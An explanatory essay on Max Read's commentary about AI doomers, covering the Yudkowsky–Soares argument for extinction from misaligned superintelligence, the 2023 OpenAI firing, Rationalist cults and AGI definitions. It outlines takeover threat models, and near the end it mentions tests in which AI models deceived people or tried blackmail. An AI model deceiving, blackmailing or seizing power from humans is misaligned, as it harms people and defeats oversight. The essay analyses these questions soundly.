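# Max Read on AI doomers and existential risk

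## Max Read, the case for AI doom, and the OpenAI crisis of 2023

Max Read is an American journalist and screenwriter who writes Read Max, a newsletter about technology, politics and internet culture. He edited the gossip and news site Gawker and New York magazine's technology site, Select All. His short biography, *Welcome to Read Max*, also lists work for The New York Times. He started the newsletter in October 2021, judging by the anniversary he marks in *Four years of Read Max on Substack*. In May 2026 he announced that he was moving it from Substack to Patreon.

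Max Read has written regularly since early 2023 about AI and about "doomers", an informal and often mocking name for people who think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. The danger they fear is called existential risk, or "x-risk", which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Read does not share this fear, but he writes mostly about the people who hold it and their habits, institutions and money, and seldom about their reasoning. Readers need to understand that reasoning first to judge what his criticism addresses.

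### The case for doom

The best-known popular statement of the case for AI doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The book came out two years after the Read essays discussed below, but Yudkowsky had been making most of its points for well over a decade. The argument is roughly as follows.

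1. Machines can surpass people. No known law of nature stops intelligence at the human level, and rich companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task.
2. Nobody designs the inside of a modern AI system. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they cannot read off from those numbers what the system is aiming at.
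3. Training a system toward a goal does not reliably give it that goal. Evolution selected human beings for passing on their genes and got creatures who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. Making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend is the problem of alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to solving it.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to get rid of humanity without any malice. People use matter and energy that it could put to other ends, and they might switch it off or build a rival.
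5. It would win.
6. There is no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it, so methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like present methods will kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

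Many readers doubt the fifth step. The book illustrates it with a story in which an AI releases a mild-seeming virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, which humanity then needs the AI to cure. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think the smartest entity around would have many routes to power, including ones no human has thought of, and that they do not predict this particular sequence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had trouble with the later part of the story, where self-replicating nanotechnology eats the surface of the earth in hours or days. He wrote that a large part of him still insisted that "there must be practical bottlenecks". Other critics dispute the sixth step and expect developers to catch and correct bad goals gradually, in systems too weak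 to do much harm. Anyone who rejects even one of steps 3 to 6 can reject the certainty in the book's title. But there is still reason to worry, because giving each step only even odds leaves a chance of extinction higher than the risk of death anyone would accept from an airliner.

### Read and the open letters

A shorter version of this reached the general public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months" (reposted in Stein-Perlman 2023, *FLI open letter*). Yudkowsky replied in Time that a pause was too little and that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement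 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

Read responded briefly to the pause letter in *The Read Max A.I. Reading List*, which he posted that same week. He called a piece by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan "the best and most straightforward response." They argued that the letter focused on science-fiction dangers and passed over harms already under way. Read appears to have written nothing about Yudkowsky's Time article, and he mentioned the extinction statement only in passing, months later.

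Read's reading list also included a paper that fits less comfortably with doubts about doom. He called *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey by Samuel Bowman of New York University, "relatively fair and straightforward". Bowman's eight points include the claims that no reliable techniques exist for steering these models, that experts cannot yet interpret their inner workings, that human performance is not an upper bound on theirs, and that they need not express their creators' values. These claims resemble steps 1, 2 and 3. Recommending the paper did not mean Read agreed with it, and Bowman was describing the language models of 2023, not a superintelligence. Still, Read had not disputed those steps. He wrote that he, "a stupid person", could not referee a dispute among researchers over what language models understand. He also called the idea that human thought has some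 special ingredient machines will always lack "knee-jerk humanism" and a dead end.

Read's complaint was about the mood around AI and who gained from it. In an early 2023 post setting out seven questions to ask about AI, he objected to an "obscurantist attitude of fear and awe" that he thought developers were encouraging. In a footnote, he made fun of investors for their shared vision of AI "killing us all someday, for some reason". He did not discuss the reason, which steps 2 to 6 are meant to supply.

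### The guide to the firing

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft then offered to hire him, and about nine in ten employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four who had voted Altman out, apologized and signed the letter too. By late Tuesday Altman had his job back. Read wrote *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* for people who hadn't followed any of this, and told them at the outset that the story was extremely funny and not important.

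Read starts with the corporate structure because it made the firing possible. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term, usually for AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost any cognitive task. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investment and pay out capped profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept legal control. Read comments that the donors who write the biggest checks end up setting a nonprofit's direction regardless of its charter, and that OpenAI's biggest check came from a software company that expected a return.

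Read says people would build such a thing because of "A.I. safety", a term that covers questions he takes more or less seriously. He considers it reasonable to ask how states might use these systems. He calls the question of what happens if someone makes a deepfake of Obama "not-insane but sort of beside-the-point". He finds it "somewhat far-fetched" to ask whether a far-future AI might torture exact software copies of people to punish them for not helping it come into existence.

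People have worried about the torture scenario. It is known as Roko's basilisk, after the user who posted it in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for years. But the basilisk is a poor stand-in for the case for doom. It requires an AI that wants to punish people for the past, a threat that can influence people before the AI exists because they imagine it, and a theory of identity in which your copy's pain is yours. None of the six steps in the case for doom requires any of these. Roko's AI was also supposed to be benevolent, doing good by horrible means, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe kills people because it is indifferent to them.

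In Read's defense, he uses the example to show how broadly people apply the word "safety", and later in the guide he states the ordinary worry plainly enough, as a belief inside OpenAI that AGI could destroy the world. But he was writing for newcomers, and the torture of software copies is the only long-term danger he explains in detail. His scale leaves out the simpler danger of a capable system with the wrong goals that nobody can stop, and it is hard to tell how he would have graded it.

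Read distinguishes between the people in the AI debate more carefully than between the questions. Commentators were already describing the firing as a battle between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available, and "decel" is a derisive term for anyone who wants to slow down. Lichtenberg (2023) reports in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen, an investor, was posting furiously about doomers that weekend. Read calls the division glib. He points out that many AI scientists think AGI is impossible, very distant, or too poorly defined to matter, and that many others care about some kinds of safety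 and not others, or favor speed at one company and caution at another.

OpenAI itself belonged to both camps. It was trying to build AGI before anyone else, which made it accelerationist, and it thought AGI might end the world, which made it "doomer". Altman's own conduct bears Read out here, since he had signed the extinction statement six months earlier while running the company at the front of the race. An organization with that creed, Read reasoned, would attract both sorts of people at every level, up to the board. This is probably the most useful observation in the guide, because it turns the crisis from a raid by outsiders into a quarrel among people who shared a premise. (A week later he was writing that the firing had confirmed "the camps had split", so the habit is evidently hard to shake.)

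Read presents Sutskever as an example of the shared premise, "almost stereotypically" a man who is semi-religious about AI. He cites Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI and recalled on a podcast that when he reported progress to Sutskever, Sutskever would reply that the real question was how to formalize what it means for an AI "to love humanity". He also cites Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's report in The Atlantic that Sutskever led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and, at a retreat for company leaders, burned a wooden effigy that represented an unaligned AI. The effigy is good evidence of a religious manner. The question about love is weaker evidence, because without the word "love" it is the alignment problem of step 3, and chief scientists ordinarily ask researchers to formalize such problems.

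Read states his own position in his last numbered footnote. He has just explained that if the board understood a man's job as building an uncontrollable superweapon, "I kinda don't trust him" would be a good enough reason to fire him. In the footnote, he adds that he is not endorsing the idea that "any computer intelligence could actually represent an existential risk". This covers every possible machine, not only OpenAI's, but he doesn't deny the claim, and he gives no reason for not endorsing it.

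### Investors and their payout

Read's main argument is about money. He writes that when ideas about extinction "come between investors and their payout, something has to give". In his account, Silicon Valley had let these ideas spread, and had even encouraged them, as long as they cost nobody any money. Once large language models began to look like a way to save on labor, a safety-minded nonprofit became an obstacle.

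Read also makes the familiar charge that doom talk is advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful enough to be worth buying. In a follow-up one week after the guide, about what its title calls the end of business-class AI doomerism, Read lists four uses that executives have for x-risk, whether or not they believe in it. It is "great marketing", and it helps them recruit researchers who do believe in it. It lets them turn specific complaints about present systems into a vague dread that nobody can act on. It also gives them grounds to ask for regulation that protects established companies.

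Read's two claims seem to conflict. If talk of extinction sells the product, investors should want more of it and value a board of believers, but if it reduces returns, it is strange advertising. Read reconciles the claims by distinguishing people for whom doomerism is "a convenient cover story" from people for whom it is "a way of life". The talk does not threaten returns until someone with a vote acts on it. But this distinction limits the first claim, because marketing can explain why executives repeated the idea but not why Sutskever held it. Even the recruiting advantage depends on there being sincere believers to recruit. Altman fits the theory imperfectly, since he said in 2015, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. A wholly cynical sales pitch would also not affect whether the six steps are sound.

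Read then predicted that Altman and his peers would go quiet about extinction, that companies would release models more often, and that doomerism would fade from public consciousness as people got used to chatbots. He suspected that Altman would no longer sign a letter like the one in May. He wrote that it is "much harder to be scared of apocalyptic A.I." once you have played around with ChatGPT. This is the closest these 2023 essays come to an argument against the belief itself, but it concerns the wrong systems. Steps 4 to 6 are about machines far more capable than the chatbot of 2023, and someone who accepted step 6 would expect familiarity with the weak version to reassure people falsely.

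### What the directors said later

In his quick summary of events, Read wrote that the reasons for the firing were "still somewhat vague" but seemed to come down to a feeling that Altman was not taking safety seriously. He also quoted evidence against this from Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, who said that the directors did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

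Witnesses have since testified about the firing under oath. Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report her saying that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", led to the decision, rather than any single act. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer but not a board member, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology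 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and the former director Tasha McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported.

This testimony was given in a lawsuit brought by a business rival, two and a half years after the fact, by people with their own decisions to defend, but it matches what the board said the day it fired Altman. Read's summary therefore looks weaker than his later hunch that the directors did not trust Altman. The two explanations overlap, because a board that exists to keep a technology safe depends on what the chief executive tells it. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and she said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the board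 inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the payout thesis needs ideas about extinction to have been the obstacle, and a dispute about whether the board could oversee the company does not show that.

Money explains Altman's return much better than it explains his removal. Read wondered how many employees had signed the letter because their wealth was tied up in company shares, and he saw that Microsoft's preferences would influence any board, regardless of the company's formal structure. Altman has more or less conceded the point. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, as California Insider reported. Read had described the struggle over power and control as a consequence of the tension over safety. The witnesses describe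 directors who doubted what Altman told them, and therefore doubted their own control of the company, before they voted.

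## Yudkowsky, the Rationalists and the charge of cult thinking

In late January 2025 a gunfight in Vermont brought national attention to a small group called the Zizians. They had broken away from the Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong forum. Read set out to explain who the Zizians were and why the Rationalists keep producing groups like them.

### The killings and the charges

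The nickname "Zizians" comes from Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on AI safety. Six people have died in violence linked to the group. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was trying to evict several members when some of them allegedly ran a sword through him. He shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. Officials concluded that he had acted in self-defense and charged two others with murder, according to WHYY's *A Delco native led cultlike ‘Zizian’ group*. That New Year's Eve, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with the murders in June 2026, according to Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*; she had denied killing them in a letter the year before. Lind was due to testify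 about the sword attack but was stabbed to death on January 17, 2025. Courthouse News reported that Maximilian Snyder was awaiting trial for his murder. Three days after Lind's death, the Border Patrol agent David Maland and a German programmer, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the Vermont shootout. Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car Maland stopped, has pleaded not guilty to murdering him and could face the death penalty. Her case had its first hearing in over a year in September 2026, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. LaSota, whom officials call the leader, faces gun and drug charges in Maryland but none for a killing. She will represent herself in the federal gun case there, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*.

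Read wrote within two weeks of the shootout, and some of his details need correcting. He calls the landlord, Curtis Lind, "Carl". He also says the group is implicated in "at least six murders", but six people died in total, and two of them, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were on the group's side. (California prosecutors do treat Borhanian's death as a murder, committed by the people whose alleged attack led Lind to shoot.) The other four, who had nothing to do with AI, were Lind, a border agent and a married couple aged 72 and 69.

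### How Read explains the cults

Rationalists think people can and should train themselves to reason better, and Read doesn't object to that. In practice, he says, it means collecting mental tricks and working through abstract thought experiments, then "attempting to live in compliance with the (often seemingly ridiculous) consequences". His best-known example is the person who reasons their way to the belief that a godlike computer intelligence is coming and that making it moral is the most important thing they could do with their time.

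That person is "more or less" Yudkowsky, whom Read calls "the godfather of the Rationalist Movement". Read introduces him as the founder of LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and as the author of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction through which many newcomers find the community. Read writes that Yudkowsky's "long history of banging on about A.I." helped to make both his anxiety and his style of thinking prominent in the industry. This is a fair sketch of his influence, but it was out of date as a statement of what he believed in 2025. Since his 2023 Time article, he had been urging governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which suggests that he did not think its arrival was inevitable.

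Read then turns to the people who join. LessWrong says the site suits people who are curious, keen on self-improvement, willing to change their minds, and unafraid "to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid". Read grants that each quality is good, but says that together they produce someone convinced of their own inadequacy, hungry for company and "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". The inadequacy is his own addition, since plenty of people enjoy improving themselves without thinking they are worthless, but his point about persuasion doesn't depend on it. Most people can dismiss an argument with "that sounds nuts". Rationalists feel they owe it a point-by-point rebuttal, and Read thinks this leaves them without a skill that keeps people out of cults.

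To Read, Rationalism ends up looking less like science or engineering and "a lot more New Age". He traces its ancestry to Scientology, Werner Erhard's est seminars and the Manson Family, though he allows that some groups under the Rationalist umbrella resemble engineers promoting the scientific method. In a footnote he calls the wider scene "eschatological", or concerned with the end of the world or a final judgment.

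The Zizians are only one of Read's cases. He describes staff at Leverage Research, a nonprofit close to the movement, hunting for "demons" that rival teams had planted in their minds. He also describes a dispute between Jessica Taylor, who wrote about psychotic breaks around MIRI, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who blamed a circle around a former head of the institute for them. Read admits that he lacks the patience to investigate it fully and concludes, "It all kinda sounds pretty culty to me!"

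### What follows about AI

If Read is right about all of this, the Rationalists' agreement on a point is weak evidence for it, because a community that is bad at rejecting arguments will accept bad ones along with good ones. If they would have come to believe in AI doom whether or not it was true, someone who put the danger at 5 percent before hearing of them should still put it at 5 percent afterward. Learning that they are prone to cults is no reason to lower that estimate. It removes one common reason for worry, that so many clever people in Berkeley are worried, but it doesn't affect the arguments for doom themselves. It also has little bearing on people like Hinton, who came to the worry after decades of building neural networks.

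The Zizians are also an awkward example of where belief in AI doom leads. LaSota had fallen out with the Rationalist institutions by 2019, after someone senior at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, told her she was probably "net negative" for the cause. That November, she and three others wore Guy Fawkes masks and barricaded one of the center's reunions. The leaflet they are said to have handed out attacks Yudkowsky by name and mocks the idea that the future can only be extinction or utopia. They cared about AI, but they also believed that eating meat was a holocaust and that each half of the brain was a separate person. Nothing in the four killings looks like an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe.

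### When "that sounds nuts" is a good reason

Read's advice is better than it looks, because few people can find the flaw in a skilled argument outside their own field, and a good enough arguer can make almost anything convincing. Alexander had made much the same point years earlier in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He described being persuaded by a crank's history of the ancient world, then equally by the rebuttal, and then by the reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that in such fields he should put very little trust in his own feeling of being convinced.

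The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only about 35 percent likely, even though no single step looks weak. A strange conclusion is therefore decent evidence of a mistake, even if the reader can't find it. Refusing to act on the conclusion also often carries little risk. If someone can't answer an argument for cutting off her parents but refuses to do it anyway, she loses little if the argument was sound and avoids a great deal of harm if it wasn't.

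The rule works badly when nobody has the experience to judge what is ordinary. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from it as moonshine. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Nobody has lived alongside machines much smarter than people, so the feeling that they can't be dangerous, or that they must be, has no record of being right. What sounds nuts also changes over time. Twenty years ago it would have sounded nuts to claim that some of the world's richest companies would openly race to build superintelligence.

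The confidence needed to act on the argument also depends on the action proposed. A 35 percent chance of catastrophe is ample reason to investigate, but not nearly enough to justify violence. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want falls between the two, because the world would lose whatever good AI might have done. A private person can reasonably leave such a proposal unexamined, but a government has staff who can examine its premises and should have them do so.

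### A Rationalist investigates

In August 2025 the magazine Asterisk published an answer from inside the community, Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan interviewed ten people connected with the Zizians, Leverage Research, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan is a Rationalist with personal ties to some of the interviewees, who included exes and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties probably made people more candid, but they also give readers some reason to expect leniency. Brennan still concedes much of what Read had said.

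Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, in a community that otherwise works well. Brennan partly blames the Sequences, the blog posts by Yudkowsky that first drew the Rationalists together. They imply that anyone who learns the art of thinking can become brilliant and happy and help to decide the future of humanity. This is "not true", Brennan writes, and it attracts people who want an authority to remake them. Many of those who ended up in the bad groups were mentally ill, out of work or estranged from their families, and had nowhere else to go. Brennan's interviews are much better evidence that such needy recruits exist than the website's welcome list from which Read inferred them. The interviews give less support to the picture of Yudkowsky as godfather. According to Brennan, he has kept his distance from community-building, surrounds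 himself with people who disagree with him, and shows little interest in running a cult.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs caused the harm, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat the beliefs as superficial and blame threats, isolation and lack of sleep. The Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which they should always escalate when threatened. Read had seen a similar claim on a website warning about the group, but noted that he couldn't find it in LaSota's own writing. Brennan is certain of it, and points out that Snyder, Lind's alleged killer, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. At Leverage, "demons" began as a metaphor for mental habits that pass from one person to another, but researchers ended up having to work around them when deciding whose turn it was to buy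 groceries.

This supports Read's claim that living by abstract reasoning is dangerous, but it gives a different explanation of why. Taylor, whom Brennan also interviewed, said that people in these groups "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." They had lost faith in experts and did not trust themselves to do better, so they looked for somebody who seemed to have worked it all out. Deferring to such a person is a different failing from being too open to argument, and it is nearly the opposite of what the Sequences were supposed to teach.

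Brennan also found that groups with a job to do in the outside world stayed fairly healthy, while those that spent their days discussing psychology and each other did not. At Leverage, the team working on a cryptocurrency tended to function better than the teams holding ten-hour sessions to debug one another's minds. At Benton House, an early group home for promising young Rationalists, residents learned to drive and found programming jobs. One of them, Mike Blume, had arrived depressed and unemployed, and used to get himself out of bed by reflecting that the future of the observable universe depended on it. He is now a programmer who gives money to AI safety and global health. He had the same sense of cosmic stakes as people in the groups that fell apart, so that sense alone can't explain why those groups did.

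The belief that AI will end the world did add pressure. Brennan describes people who hold this belief, find that they lack the skills to help prevent the disaster, and attach themselves to any project that seems to offer them a role. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that people living with that intensity lose their sense of proportion, until a gunfight with the police feels about as serious as an argument over who washed the dishes.

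Some of Brennan's closing advice is a qualified version of Read's rule. Brennan says people should trust a chain of reasoning less as it gets longer and more abstract, especially when it concludes that harm is permissible or that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. The case for doom is fairly abstract, and many people have taken it to mean that nothing else matters, but Brennan lists the early warnings about AI among the things Rationalists got right. The two positions are compatible because people can trust an argument less without rejecting it, and because Brennan also tells readers to test their beliefs against reality. Researchers can do that for some steps of the case for doom by studying existing AI systems.

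Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Brennan interviewed no former Zizians, because there are none, and calls the account of the group's inner life speculative. One interviewee suspected that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Neither Brennan nor Read compares Rationalists with other groups of similar size, such as churches or theater companies, so the tendency they both try to explain may not be unusual.

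### Critics who also attack the belief

Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, compared AI alarm to religion more than eight years before Read's essay, in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said that if strangers in robes come to the door with an argument you can't refute, you can judge the argument itself or consider how the group looks from outside. He thought AI alarm failed both tests. From outside, he saw it as a religion for people who don't believe in God but expect to build one, and he thought it encouraged grandiosity in its followers.

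Cegłowski then went through the premises, which Read does not do. He complained that nobody had defined intelligence well enough to say what much more of it would be. He doubted that a superior mind gets its way, and asked how Stephen Hawking would have put an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also doubted that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal relentlessly, citing a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing video games. These objections bear on the steps in which a superintelligence acts against people and wins. The cat example is funny but weak, because Hawking could have asked somebody to help, and humans generally do decide what happens to cats. But it reflects a broader doubt that thinking power turns into physical power quickly or easily, and Aaronson had the same doubt about the final part of Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

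Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticized the book itself in a November 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and the analogy with evolution instead of evidence from real AI systems. They also argue that the theory is unfalsifiable, because it treats a model's bad behavior as confirmation but discounts good behavior on the grounds that the real test comes only with superintelligence. This criticism is fair when applied to the claim that the first serious failure will also be the last, since nobody can check that in advance and survive being wrong. It is less fair when applied to the claim that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, which researchers already test on current models. The opposite forecast, that developers will keep catching problems in time, is just as untested at the level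 of superintelligence.

The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training models and wants the whole economy automated. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would probably put it out of business. Read's habit of asking who gets paid is useful here because it gives readers a reason to check the founders' argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

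Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to sharing Read's view of the believers, but he rejects the conclusion many readers would draw from it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he warns against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention, using the language of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He also denies that anyone can show from first principles that AI will turn on humanity. Yet he says the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. Amodei sells AI, and a reputation for sober concern may help his company. But he bases his worry partly on tests in which Anthropic's own models deceived people or tried to blackmail them. People can dispute what those tests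 imply for stronger systems, but the habits of the Rationalists have no bearing on the answer.

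## Forecasts of artificial general intelligence and who profits from them

In the winter of 2024–25, several prominent journalists told their readers that AGI was close and that skeptics were fooling themselves. Read answered them in March 2025 with his essay *The A.I. backlash backlash*. He went further the next month in *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review.

### The journalists' case

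Casey Newton, who writes about technology companies, opened the argument in December 2024 with a column against "the phony comforts of AI skepticism". He thought critics outside the industry were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while the people who build AI kept raising the ceiling. In January the forecaster Nate Silver complained that the American left was "totally out to lunch" on the subject. In March Ezra Klein of The New York Times published an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Klein said that person after person, in the labs and in government, had told him AGI would arrive within two or three years. His colleague Kevin Roose wrote that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand".

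Klein wanted people to prepare, though he admitted that nobody knew quite what preparing would involve, because nobody knew what AI would do to jobs or to war. His argument holds up even if his sources have the date wrong. A government that plans for a change that comes late has wasted some effort, but one that ignores a change that comes early has no time left to plan. The insiders also had an advantage over their critics, since they use new systems before the public does. And Klein had tried the technology himself. He asked Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports, about the strain that polarized parties put on the American constitution. He judged the result at least as good as the median report his past teams could have produced in days. (Read noticed that in this example AI replaced Klein's staff and not Klein. The technology "has a way of making people think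 like bosses", he wrote.)

### What Read concedes

Read agreed with a good deal of this. He disliked the "smug wholesale dismissiveness" he saw on the social network Bluesky. He wrote that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022, that newer models cited sources a user could check, and that people with no financial or ideological stake had found real uses for them. He used AI himself to transcribe audio and to find words he couldn't quite recall. He hoped more people would use it, because regular users would learn its faults and stop treating it as an "unchallengeable godhead".

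He was less impressed by Deep Research. He thought its long, confident reports persuaded people that the models were improving as fast as ever when the evidence increasingly pointed to a slowdown, but that judgment now looks wrong.

Read also wondered whom the columnists were arguing with. Newton named the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then admitted that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake. Silver seemed to be answering two tweets, and Klein named nobody. In the CJR interview, Read added that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". He is probably right about the newspapers, but that is evidence only of who was complacent, not of how near AGI is.

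In the same interview he said he would love to see a believer explain why AI would succeed when crypto had not. His own essay contains much of the answer. People with no money invested in AI were using it because it helped them with their work, which crypto never did for most people.

### A word without a test

Read wishes journalists would stop using the term AGI, and he told CJR, "I don't think it means anything." He writes that AGI has no accepted test and could not have one, because cultures define and redefine "intelligence" and nobody can measure the moment a machine acquires it. He asks whether people who say AGI is coming soon mean a superintelligence, software that does "email jobs", or only that AI companies will stop losing money.

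Definitions of AGI differ. Buchanan told Klein that AGI could do almost any cognitive task a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that works only on a computer might meet Buchanan's definition but not OpenAI's, since much valuable work is physical. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the five-level scale of AI progress OpenAI drew up in 2024 did not include the term AGI. Altman and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella later made clear on a joint podcast that they had no shared definition, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

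This seriously weakens Klein's best evidence. If one of his sources meant office software and another meant a superintelligence, they were using the same term for different forecasts. A reporter who hears "AGI in two years" should ask what the system will be able to do.

The term AGI is vague, but it still has content. Though Buchanan's definition is imprecise in borderline cases, a pocket calculator plainly doesn't meet it, and neither did the chatbots of 2023. Machines can also beat people at a task before anyone settles what intelligence is, as they did at chess. The case for doom requires a system that can outmaneuver humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares could make the whole argument without the term AGI.

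### The $100 billion definition

Read's best example is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which he says contains one of the few verifiable definitions of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The technology publication The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a test for AGI. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board would decide, at its "reasonable discretion", whether the company had reached AGI.

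AGI in this sense has almost nothing to do with the AGI that frightens people, because a dull, dependable office product could earn $100 billion and a system capable of killing everyone might earn nothing.

Read's essay noted that loose talk of AGI might benefit Altman directly, because a declaration would let OpenAI out of the partnership. He told CJR more strongly that journalists who treat AGI as real were doing Altman "a big fucking favor". It is not obvious how they would be helping him. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, and press coverage could not bring it closer to the $100 billion. But the test concerned what its systems could earn, not what they had earned, so a board that wanted to declare AGI early would have had an easier time if the press had been announcing it for years. The threat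 of a declaration was also useful to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) called the board's power a possible leverage point and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Altman probably did gain a little from the talk, but the evidence supports the cautious claim in Read's essay better than the stronger one he made to CJR.

The companies have since dismantled the clause. Under terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. The companies named no panelists and published no criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained. They changed the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress",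 in the words of Microsoft (2026). Willison took that phrase to mean the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

The clause ended in April, which allows a rough check on how much it mattered. If executives had been talking up powerful AI mainly to escape Microsoft, they should have gone quiet after that, but they got louder. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that by September Altman and other OpenAI leaders were saying AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. They could still have had a financial motive, because by then OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

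### The insiders' record on dates

Read writes that AI insiders "have been whispering stuff like this for years" and that even the smartest of them have little credibility on timelines, but he does not list their failed predictions. He quotes only one dated forecast, that AI would "nuke the bottom third of performers" in computer jobs within 24 months, and attributes it to the self-promoters who crowded Twitter in 2023, not to researchers.

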